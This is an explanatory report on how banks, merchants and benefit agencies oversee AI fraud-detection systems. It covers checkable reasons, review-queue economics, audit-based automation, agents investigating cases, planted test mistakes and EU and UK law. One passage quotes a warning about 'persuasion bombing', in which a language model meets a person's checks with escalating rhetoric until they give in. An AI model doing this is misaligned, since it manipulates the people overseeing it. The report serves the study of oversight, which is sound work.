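Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time, a mistake costs $80, and an analyst's time costs $1 a minute. A check that always finds the mistake is worth up to $8. Investigating the case from scratch takes ten minutes and costs $10, so it isn't worthwhile, but opening a cited document takes one minute and costs $1, so it is. If the advice is wrong only 1% of the time, the check is worth 80 cents, and even opening the document costs too much. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related research, which concluded that motivating people to check an AI can become harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

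When checking is no easier than doing the work, people may do the work again. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants overseeing an AI that graded students' tests at first planned to regrade every test by hand. A bank whose analysts did the same would get an independent opinion but save no time.

Some evidence from medicine supports explanations that people can check. Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026) reports that visual annotations helped clinicians make better decisions, and that ignoring correct advice hurt their accuracy more than trusting wrong advice. A clinician can judge the marked area independently. Heatmaps on faces helped volunteers much less, perhaps because few of them knew what a fake mouth or eye looks like.

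Results from the MIT Solve competition also fit this account. In the earlier version of the paper, a rationale made evaluators follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but did not change how often they followed it on objective criteria, which they could check against the proposal. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection also overrode it more, especially if they had a rationale. However, they may have clicked more because they already disagreed with the AI and were looking for grounds to override it.

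Results across the field are mixed. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which reliance got worse and six with no clear effect. They list feature-based explanations, the usual kind in fraud work, among the interventions with no clear effect. Those that helped include second opinions and designs that account for the effort of checking.

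### Reasons that a fraud analyst can check

A feature attribution mostly fails this test. It may say that an unfamiliar device added 190 points to the score, and the analyst can confirm that the device is new. But honest customers also buy new phones, and the analyst has no way to check whether 190 points is the right amount. Other reasons lead to evidence that could show the system to be wrong:

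| Reason on the screen | What the analyst can check | How the system could turn out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The payslip names a different employer from the application. | Both documents, with the relevant lines marked | One name is the employer's trading name. |
| The delivery address appears in an earlier fraud. | The record of the earlier case | The address is another flat in the same building. |
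| Another customer has the same phone number. | The bank's record for that number | The two customers are a married couple. |
| The account passed on money within minutes of receiving it. | The payments themselves | The customer was moving savings between their own accounts. |

In each case the analyst can reach the evidence faster than by starting from scratch. The same approach would help with written rationales. At the Singapore bank, a link to the field behind the 32-year-old "entity" would have let the analyst check in seconds whether that was the customer's age.

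A citation can still mislead. An analyst who opens a cited payslip can see whether the system read it correctly, but not whether it is genuine. Checking that would take a call to the employer on a phone number from another source. The system also selects which facts to cite, so an analyst who checks four suspicious facts and finds them all true may never see the ten years of ordinary payments that suggest there was no fraud.

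Questioning the language model is not an independent check either, so the analyst needs to look at the record outside the conversation. Steven Randazzo, a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, warns of "persuasion bombing", in which a model responds to a person's checks with increasingly strong rhetoric until the person gives in.

No published experiment appears to have compared checkable reasons with feature attributions among fraud analysts. Such a test would need some cases where the cited evidence reveals the system's error and others where the system is wrong but the evidence looks sound. If the account is right, checkable reasons should lead to more corrective overrides in the first group and little or no improvement in the second.

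### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach changes the timing of the advice rather than its content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Depending on the design, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

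As with deepfake detectors, analysts who give their own answer before seeing the system's keep their judgement separate from it. They also have to choose between the two answers whenever they disagree.

The merchant's analysts would need more time if they had to decide before seeing the score. Excluding escalations, they took about 44 seconds per order with the details alone and 38 seconds with the score. Deciding first and then reconsidering for ten seconds would take 54 seconds, which adds about 4.4 hours of work per 1,000 orders compared with showing the score from the start. Analysts might also resent having to work out an answer the system has already produced. Under pressure, some would probably click anything to reveal the score, so their first answer would not serve as a check on it.

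People can also become too attached to their first answer. Volunteers who judged deepfakes before seeing a detector's verdict often kept their wrong answers even when the detector was very accurate. Suppose that deciding first makes reviewers in the worked example follow advice less often, 80% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Corrective overrides would double from 4 to 8, but detrimental overrides would also double, from 8 to 16, and accuracy would fall from 76% to 72%. The merchant would still save money if the overrides all concerned $100 orders that the system recommended approving, because catching four more frauds would save $1,200 and refusing eight more honest customers would cost $640.

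The usual experimental design makes it harder to predict how analysts behave at work. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, because researchers need that answer to calculate RAIR and RSR. Most fraud analysts see the score from the start. If deciding first reduces overreliance, these studies probably underestimate how often analysts follow wrong advice.

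Adding friction to a good warning does not always improve it. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI tried to steer people towards a hotel with a higher price and a lower rating. Half of those who received no warning chose it, compared with 13% of those who received a plain warning at the right moment. A version that added friction through cognitive forcing did not measurably improve on no warning, although the difference between the two versions was too small to show that the plain one was better.

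A bank can ask reviewers for their own judgement first, then show them the AI's with evidence that is easy to check. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document assessment tool that requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. The screen then shows the two side by side, marks the differences, and links each AI conclusion to an excerpt from the document and the relevant policy clause. With a tool like this, a benefit officer who had accepted a claim could go straight to the line in the bank statement that led the system to reject it.

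## Designing the review queue

Analysts can review only one order at a time, so a merchant or bank has to choose which cases to send them. It can base this choice on what each kind of mistake costs, what a review costs, and how often its analysts are right.

### When declining costs less than approving

Suppose an order of value v has a probability p of being fraudulent. On the merchant's estimates, the ones behind percent dollar regret, a missed fraud costs 3v and a refused honest order costs 0.8v, so the expected costs are:

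approve: p × 3v

decline: (1 − p) × 0.8v

Declining costs less when p × 3v > (1 − p) × 0.8v, which gives the cut-off mentioned earlier:

p > 0.8 / (3 + 0.8) ≈ 21%

The value of the order cancels out, so the cut-off is the same for a $10 order and a $1,000 one, but it depends on the cost estimates. If a refused honest order cost 1.5 times its value, the merchant should decline an order only when the probability of fraud is above 33%.

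The same formula shows what a given cut-off implies about costs. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a set of test data on fraudulent bank account applications, uses the cut-off at which its model wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants. That cut-off was a fraud probability of 5.1%, which makes sense only if missing a fraud costs about 19 times as much as refusing an honest applicant. A bank that sets a limit on false alarms is therefore implicitly assuming how much a missed fraud costs relative to a false alarm.

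The rule needs a probability, so the merchant first has to convert the fraud score, which runs from 0 to 1000, by finding out what share of past orders at each score was fraudulent.

### When a review pays for itself

A review costs money, and analysts make mistakes. With r for the cost of a review, H for the analysts' catch rate and F for their false alarm rate, the expected cost of sending an order to review is:

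review: r + p × (1 − H) × 3v + (1 − p) × F × 0.8v

A review is worthwhile if this is less than the cost of approving and less than the cost of declining. Those two conditions give the edges of the review band:

lower edge = (r + 0.8v × F) / (3v × H + 0.8v × F)

upper edge = (0.8v × (1 − F) − r) / (0.8v × (1 − F) + 3v × (1 − H))

In the more realistic of the two experiments, the merchant's analysts caught 49.3% of frauds and declined 12% of honest orders when they saw the score. If a review costs $1, the edges for a $100 order are:

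lower edge = (1 + 9.6) / (147.9 + 9.6) ≈ 6.7%

upper edge = (70.4 − 1) / (70.4 + 152.1) ≈ 31%

The merchant should approve the order automatically below 6.7%, decline it automatically above 31%, and pay for a review in between.

| Order value | Band for these analysts | Band for analysts who never make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | No review pays | 8% to 69% |
| $10 | 12% to 27% | 3% to 88% |
| $100 | 6.7% to 31% | 0.3% to 99% |
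| $1,000 | 6.2% to 32% | 0.03% to 99.9% |

For all but the smallest orders, the analysts' mistakes narrow the band far more than their wages do. Even if reviews were free, the band for a $100 order would run only from a 6.1% to a 32% chance of fraud. Above 32%, the merchant loses less by declining the order than by sending it to analysts who miss half of all frauds.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of security alerts where analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. When they review every alert instead of about one in eight, false alarms fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts now dismiss some attacks that the software had flagged correctly.

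The band calculation assumes that analysts are equally good at every level of risk. They probably catch more of the blatant frauds, which would raise the band's upper edge. A merchant should therefore measure catch rates separately for low-risk and high-risk orders.

### More cases than the team can review

If the band contains more orders than the analysts have time to review, they should start with those where a review saves the most. With the same figures, reviewing a $1,000 order with an 8% chance of fraud saves about $29 compared with approving it. Reviewing a $100 order with a 21% chance saves about $22. A queue sorted by fraud score would put the $100 order first.

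Timing also matters, especially for payments that nobody can reverse. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, a transfer goes through if no analyst has reviewed it by then, so leaving an alert unreviewed has the same result as approving the transfer.

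The researchers compared two rules. The first held transfers above a fixed score and blocked those above a higher fixed score. The second raised the cut-off for holding a transfer as the queue grew, and blocked transfers only after a review.

| Rule | Analysts | Alerts that expired | Stolen money stopped before it left | Stolen money lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-offs | 6 | 2% | 57% | 12% |
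| Fixed cut-offs | 3 | 77% | 24% | 32% |
| Adjusts to the queue | 6 | 1% | 52% | 22% |
| Adjusts to the queue | 3 | 12% | 40% | 31% |

With six analysts, the fixed cut-offs lost much less money, partly because blocking the highest-scoring payments takes no analyst time, but this advantage disappeared with three analysts. Scheduling mattered as much as team size. When six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts under the fixed rule expired, compared with 2% when the same hours were scheduled to match the flow of payments.

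These figures depend on guesses by Zeimarani and colleagues that a typical review takes six minutes, and that analysts stop 85% of transfers from hijacked accounts but only 55% of those that a deceived customer has authorised. The estimates of permanent losses are also optimistic, because the simulation assumes that every bank in Brazil applies the same rule to the thieves' later transfers.

A bank can shorten its queue by sending only near-certain cases to analysts, but it then misses most of the crime. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, set their model so that about 90% of its alerts would be correct. On 1.43 million artificial transactions, it raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. About one transaction in a thousand was laundering, so the model found roughly one case in twenty.

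### Choosing who decides each case

The calculations so far treat all analysts as equally skilled, but one may be better at spotting stolen cards and another at spotting false applications. A method called learning to defer estimates how likely the model and each analyst are to be right about a case, then assigns the case to one of them.

Always assigning a case to the best person does not work when everyone's time is limited. Suppose two analysts, Dora and Emil, each have time for one more case. The table shows the expected cost of their mistakes.

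| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | $10 | $12 |
| Case 2 | $15 | $40 |

Dora is better at both. If the software deals with case 1 first and gives it to her, Emil gets case 2 and the total is $50. Giving case 1 to Emil and case 2 to Dora costs only $27. The software therefore has to consider a whole batch of cases together:

minimise Σ (expected cost of case i with decider j), over all the assignments

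Each case must go to exactly one decider, and no analyst may get more cases than their limit.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind for fraud alerts. Many earlier methods needed every analyst's decision on every past case, which would be very expensive to collect. This system needs only one decision per case, because a single model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input. In tests with nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average, but in one of the six scenarios it did no better than assigning cases at random.

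FiFAR, a dataset the same research group had released a few months earlier, gave a less encouraging result. It contains decisions by 50 artificial analysts on account applications. The researchers created each decision by reversing the correct answer with a probability that depended on the application and, for most analysts, on the fraud score. Some analysts wrongly reject older applicants more often, and some follow the score closely.

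In mixed teams drawn from the 50 analysts, random assignment led to errors equivalent to about 750 missed frauds, compared with 918 for the model alone. Choosing analysts by their predicted mistakes did worse than random assignment, at about 780. It did better only in teams of analysts whose behaviour was easier to predict. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at catching them, and a real bank would have the same difficulty.

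Neither test involved real analysts. A real team might also object, because the software could give the best analyst the hardest cases, making that person's results look poor. In the 2024 paper, Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which makes comparisons fair and lets the software track changes in people's skills.

### Why past outcomes mislead

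To set cut-offs or assign cases, a bank needs to know which past payments were fraudulent, but its records are distorted because it rarely learns whether a payment it declined was legitimate. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a past case.

Suppose a merchant receives 1,000 orders from new devices, and 100 of them are fraudulent. Its system declines 100 orders, including 60 of the fraudulent ones, and approves the other 900, including the remaining 40.

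| How the merchant treats declined orders | Frauds counted | Apparent fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them all as fraud | 140 of 1,000 | 14% |
| Leaves them out | 40 of 900 | 4.4% |
| Knows the truth | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

The first method counts 40 honest orders as fraud, which trains the next model to repeat the system's mistakes. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes how this error carries over from one model to the next. The second method makes orders from new devices look safer than they are.

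Reports of fraud also arrive late. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), an investigation takes minutes to days, and outside reports of fraud take days to weeks. For money laundering, Nahimana and Gaba put the delay at months. If half of all frauds come to light within a month, a merchant that counts last month's fraud today will see only half of it.

Random selection fixes the first problem. The merchant could let through one in ten of its declined orders, chosen at random, and count each outcome ten times. Of the 100 declined orders, it would release ten, and on average six would be fraudulent. That gives the correct estimate of 6 × 10 + 40 = 100 frauds. If each order were worth $100, the six frauds would cost $1,800, and serving the four honest customers would save $320. Ten orders are too few for a reliable estimate, so the merchant would have to do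 this for some time.

Investigating the randomly chosen orders before deciding on them avoids most of the losses from fraud, but takes analysts' time. Insurers can also use chance to select claims. They usually investigate only the most suspicious ones, so they can learn the wrong pattern. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends making the selection partly random. If an insurer has time to investigate one of three claims, with estimated fraud probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it would pick each with that probability instead of always picking the most suspicious one.

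Even with random selection, the bank has to wait to see whether a payment is reported as fraud before counting it as honest, and by then fraudsters may have changed their methods.

### Automating only where recent audits support it

Deng built a framework around both problems in August 2026. It treats automatic approval and automatic blocking as permissions that the bank must keep earning with recent evidence. The bank first sets a limit for each, for example that no more than 2% of automatic approvals may be fraudulent. In each period it then takes seven steps:

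1. It picks cases for audit at random, each with the same known probability.
2. It uses only those audits whose outcomes have had time to arrive.
3. For every possible cut-off, it counts the audits and the mistakes within a time window it chose in advance, and works out the average age of this evidence.
4. It calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate and adds an allowance for change since the audits. It authorises the cut-off only if the total is within the limit.
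5. It adopts the highest authorised cut-off for approving and the lowest for blocking. If none passes, it switches off that kind of automation.
6. If the two regions overlap, it keeps automatic approval and switches off automatic blocking.
7. It sends all other cases to analysts, and adds the audits of automated cases to the analysts' workload.

The upper estimate U in step 4 is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with k mistakes in n audits. With q = k/n, it is the value above q that solves:

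n × [ q × ln(q/U) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − U)) ] = ln(1/δ)

Here δ is the accepted risk of authorising an unsafe cut-off. The framework divides a total risk of 5% among all the cut-offs and periods it tests, so δ for each test is tiny.

In one example from online shopping, the bank had 6,643 usable audits, of which 85 (1.28%) were frauds. With δ at about 0.0004, U was 1.906%, just within the 2% limit, so the system could approve payments with a score up to 0.0373. It approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments and left 490 to analysts, who also had to audit 308 of the approved ones. Analysts therefore had 798 payments to review, or 24.4% of the total. Later, 41 of the 2,777 approved payments (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent.

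That example made no allowance for changes in the fraud rate. The evidence was 15 days old on average, and the upper estimate was only 0.094 percentage points below the limit. If the bank had allowed for the rate to rise by even 0.01 percentage points a day, this cut-off would have failed, though a stricter one might have passed. Deng proves that some assumption about change is necessary, because audits of past payments alone cannot guarantee anything about today's payments.

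The framework automated most cases in all three of the main datasets when it made no allowance for change:

| Data | Cases automated | Cases a person reviewed, including audits | Limit on fraud among automatic approvals | Actual fraud among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 84.4% | 24.1% | 2% | 1.38% |
| Card payments (ULB) | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.1% | 0.013% |
| Bitcoin transactions (Elliptic++) | 81.3% | 43.1% | 2% | 1.93% |

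The first two percentages in each row add up to more than 100% because people also audited some of the automated cases. Nearly all the automated decisions were approvals. The evidence was never strong enough to justify automatically blocking online or card payments.

More auditing can reduce reviewers' work, up to a point. For online payments, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% cut the share of cases people reviewed from 27.0% to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. At an audit rate of 30%, the audits themselves pushed the share up to 37.6%.

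The workload can also rise well above its average. For card payments, an average of 46% of cases went to a person, but in at least one period in twenty, every case did. A bank that hired only enough analysts for the average would have had a backlog in those periods.

Deng simulated all the audits by taking datasets with known answers, hiding the answers, and revealing a random selection after a delay. The delay was three days for online payments. For card payments it was three hours, much shorter than the days or weeks that fraud reports take. With a 10% audit rate for card payments, lengthening the delay from zero to seven hours cut the availability of authorisation from 25.4% to 2.9%.

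The simulated audits were also always correct. If a bank's analysts missed half of all frauds, the 85 they found in the example would imply about 170 actual frauds, or 2.6% of the audited payments. The bank would then have authorised a cut-off that broke its own limit.

The allowance for change is hard to choose, and no standard figure will suit every bank. With a daily allowance of 2.5% of the limit, automation of online payment decisions fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. But on a separate set of artificial account applications, a monthly allowance of 10% of the limit left 99.2% of cases automated, although Deng had expected all automation to stop.

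### Agents that investigate a case

A bank can also try to shorten the queue by giving uncertain cases to an AI agent first. In the July 2026 study, Sharma tested an agent on 60 artificial mobile-money transactions, half of them fraudulent. The classifier (the model that produces the fraud score) had given each one a fraud probability between 20% and 80%. The agent could look up the transaction, the score with its feature attribution, the accounts' links to other accounts, and the most similar past cases. It then had to choose "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and write a rationale.

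The agent was right in 39 cases (65.0%). Classifying as fraud every transaction that the classifier scored at 50% or higher was right in 43 (71.7%). The agent departed from the classifier's answer eight times, and six of those changes were wrong. Each time, the classifier had rated fraud as more likely, but the agent decided the transaction was not fraud because it resembled an honest past case more closely than a fraudulent one.

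For example, one fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 went to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier put the chance of fraud at 67.7%. The agent called that score its strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious, but still wrongly decided that the withdrawal was honest.

With only eight disagreements, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, and newer models may well do better. But the study provides no evidence that this agent improved on the score it was given, and its rationales were as coherent for wrong verdicts as for right ones.

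The agent never used the option to escalate, so a bank cannot rely on an agent like this to refer cases to a person. Sharma devised a rule that sends a case to a person if the agent's answer differs from the classifier's and the score is at most 35% or at least 65%. This rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong about both. However, Sharma wrote the rule after seeing the results. Even if a person had decided both cases correctly, the total would have been 41 right answers, fewer than the classifier's 43.

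Sending all eight disagreements to a person would have been better. If that person made no mistakes, the number of correct decisions would have risen to 45. The agent had agreed with 15 of the classifier's 17 mistakes, so those 15 would have stayed hidden. It saw the classifier's score before it decided, so its agreement was weak confirmation. A bank should therefore also send people a random sample of the cases on which the two agree.

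Stronger agents can still go wrong if they learn from misleading records. *Argo-Bench* (2026) includes a simulated task in which an agent must find couriers who steal orders among 308 couriers whom the company's risk system had warned but never removed. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, treated the system's earlier actions as the truth about who was stealing. One of the several statistical models it built ranked couriers very well by that standard (an AUC of 0.932), but the records were reliable in only one direction.

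The mistake was not entirely the agent's, because the instructions had recommended these records. Its report also warned that the records did not prove intent. A reviewer who saw only the 0.932 could easily have missed the problem. The person who checks an agent's work needs to know both where its answers came from and how accurately it reproduced them.

Sharma suggests limiting agents to gathering the evidence and preparing the file, while a person or a fixed rule makes the decision. No one has yet tested whether this would save analysts time or improve their decisions.

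### Finding out whether reviewers catch mistakes

Managers often look at how frequently reviewers override the system, but that rate alone doesn't measure how good the reviewers' decisions are. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 cases, including 40 in which the system's recommendation is wrong, and each team overrides 40 recommendations. Both teams have an override rate of 4%, even if one corrected all 40 errors and the other overrode 40 correct recommendations.

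| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Corrective overrides | 36 | 2 |
| Detrimental overrides | 4 | 38 |
| Correct decisions | 992 | 924 |

Team A finds nearly all of the mistakes, while team B does about as well as if it had picked 40 cases at random. A very low override rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the system is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, therefore lists the detection and overriding of wrong outputs among the things to measure.

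A bank can count the two kinds of override separately only if it knows which recommendations were wrong, and for most cases it does not. It can solve this by planting test cases in the queue. The bank takes old cases with known outcomes and attaches wrong recommendations to some and right ones to others. It can then measure how often reviewers correct the wrong recommendations and how often they needlessly overrule the right ones.

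If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, a bank would have to wait for about 10,000 cases to see 100 natural mistakes, but it can plant 100 whenever it likes. Planting more mistakes gives a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If a team catches 60 of 100 planted mistakes, its true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If it catches 6 of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

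The planted mistakes should resemble real ones, and the safest way to do this is to reuse mistakes the system has made. They should also be rare, because a queue full of planted frauds would make reviewers look more alert than they normally are. Volunteers in the deepfake experiments caught many more fakes when half of the clips were fake than when a fifth were.

Planted cases may also help analysts maintain their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it, because people get little practice at the rare cases where those skills matter most. Regular planted cases with quick feedback would give analysts some of that practice.

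A blind second review tests reviewers on current cases. A second analyst decides a random sample of cases without seeing the fraud score, any explanation or the first analyst's decision. If the two disagree, someone investigates further. With 1,000 cases a day, reviewing a 5% sample would take about 37 minutes if each case took 44 seconds, as it did for the merchant's analysts when they had no score.

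The comparison also shows how strongly the system influences people. Suppose one group of analysts sees the system's score and declines 2% of the orders it rates as safe, while another group reviews the same orders without the score and declines 10%. The score is changing analysts' decisions, and the bank can investigate the orders on which the groups disagree to learn whether it is improving them. Agreement proves less, because both analysts may have missed the same fraud.

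### Paying people to stay alert

Reviewers also need a reason to keep checking when the system is nearly always right. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's account of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, vigilance becomes more expensive as an AI's mistakes become rarer, so a company may sensibly accept the mistakes, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff attentive.

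A simple example shows why the price rises. Suppose a careful check costs an analyst $1 worth of effort and always finds the system's mistake if there is one, while an analyst who skips the check just accepts the recommendation. The bank can't see who checks, so it pays a bonus for each correct decision. Checking changes the outcome only when the system is wrong, so it is worth the effort only if:

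chance that the system is wrong × bonus ≥ $1

| System is wrong in | Bonus needed per correct decision |
|---|---|
| 10% of cases | $10 |
| 1% of cases | $100 |
| 0.1% of cases | $1,000 |

The bank would have to pay this bonus on almost every case, since almost every decision is correct anyway. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on the accuracy of people's decisions, the cost of maintaining any given level of effort grows without limit as the system's mistakes become rarer, however the bonus is designed. Spot checks on ordinary cases do not help, because the system is right about nearly all of those too.

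One proposed solution is to plant mistakes and pay reviewers for finding them. If 5% of cases contain one and the bonus for correcting it is $20, a reviewer who checks carefully earns an average of 5% × $20 = $1 per case, however rare the system's own mistakes are. The bank pays about $1 per case instead of $100 or $1,000.

The proof assumes that people care only about money and effort, and Yin and colleagues tested their scheme with simulated data labellers. Fraud analysts may also check carefully out of professional pride or fear of dismissal. The model leaves out one way they can cheat: when the only choices are to approve or decline, an analyst can correct every planted mistake and collect every bonus by overriding every recommendation. The bank therefore has to plant correct recommendations as well, and deduct money for each one that the analyst overrides.

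## What the law asks of human review, and a benefit system where it failed

European and British law give people extra rights when software makes an important decision about them without real human involvement, so a court may have to judge whether a reviewer made a decision or only passed on the software's output. Michigan used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud. The state later withdrew most of the accusations it reviewed, including more than two in five of those an investigator had handled.

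### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out its conditions in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. Article 22 applies only if all three of these are true:

- There is a decision.
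- It rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.
- It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The CJEU treats the rule as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even when an exception applies, the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

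The GDPR's preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. A bank still needs a law that permits such decisions and lays down safeguards, or one of the other two exceptions, because the preamble alone is not enough.

When the online merchant's system declines an order that scores above 617, no person is involved, so the first two conditions probably hold. The third is doubtful, because losing a $100 purchase rarely has a serious effect on anyone. A frozen bank account or a stopped benefit is far more likely to meet it.

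A decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a person clicks "decline". According to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*, European and British regulators expect reviewers to check the recommendation actively, consider all the available data and any other relevant factors, and challenge the system where necessary. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the required level of human involvement remains unclear, and that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person really made the decision.

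### When the score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked what data it held about her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that if lenders draw so strongly on a score, calculating it is already an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score to the applicant, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

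The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks. The outcome of the SCHUFA case depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, points out. If a bank's analysts refuse 98 of every 100 applicants to whom an outside company gives a high fraud score, the situation resembles that case. If they refuse only 60, they seem to have a real choice.

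But the CJEU set no percentage, and frequent agreement may only mean that the score is accurate. A bank therefore needs records of what its analysts examined, as well as what they decided, to show that they make the decisions.

### What explanation a person is owed

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. But the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

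The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people in her position have a right to an explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. The main purpose is to let them give their view and contest the decision, so the explanation has to be short and clear. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be.

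The feature attributions that fraud analysts see do not directly provide that information. In the earlier example with two features, an order from an unfamiliar device with mismatched addresses scored 610. The Shapley values gave the device 190 points and the addresses 120. From a familiar device, the order would have scored 380, not the 420 a customer might get by subtracting 190 from 610. With matching addresses, it would have scored 450, not 490. Subtraction gives the wrong score because the two features add more together than they do separately. It would be more useful to tell the customer that the merchant approves orders that score below 500, so it would have approved this one if either detail had been different.

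A thief could also learn from that sentence what to change. The ruling lets companies protect trade secrets and other people's data, but not by refusing to explain. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The CJEU did not address the risk that fraudsters might exploit explanations.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

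The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law, and this change has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

The Act is more permissive than the EU rule. It generally allows significant automated decisions, as long as people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health data.

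The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that reviewers need the relevant data, the authority to change the outcome, and training in the system's logic and limits. They must also assess the case before the decision takes effect. It gives the example of an automatic freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud, which can be a significant decision.

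Under the draft, occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A bank can still use random audits of automatic approvals and refusals to measure how often the software is wrong.

A reviewer can give some cases in a queue meaningful review and others almost none. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with one click because of a low automated score. A fraud analyst might likewise study expensive orders but accept the system's decision on cheap ones with one click.

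These criteria mostly concern how a reviewer works rather than how many mistakes they catch. A well-trained analyst with full authority could read every file and still accept most of the system's wrong recommendations, as people in many experiments did.

### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

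Most fraud systems at banks and merchants fall outside these duties. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but the 2024 text exempts software for detecting financial fraud from that entry. The list does not include the screening of online orders.

The list's entry on public benefits has no exemption for fraud detection. It covers AI systems that authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. However, the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so a simple program that compares wages with benefit claims might not be covered.

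None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. In December 2026, a European benefit agency therefore has to comply with the GDPR's rules on automated decisions but not yet with Article 14.

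Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone will be able to enforce the duty on automation bias. The Act places it on providers, who control the screen and the instructions. But heavy workloads, poor training and tiredness also cause automation bias, and the deployer largely controls these. A provider might add a warning to the manual and consider the duty fulfilled. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning should not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. They also argue that deployers should share the duty.

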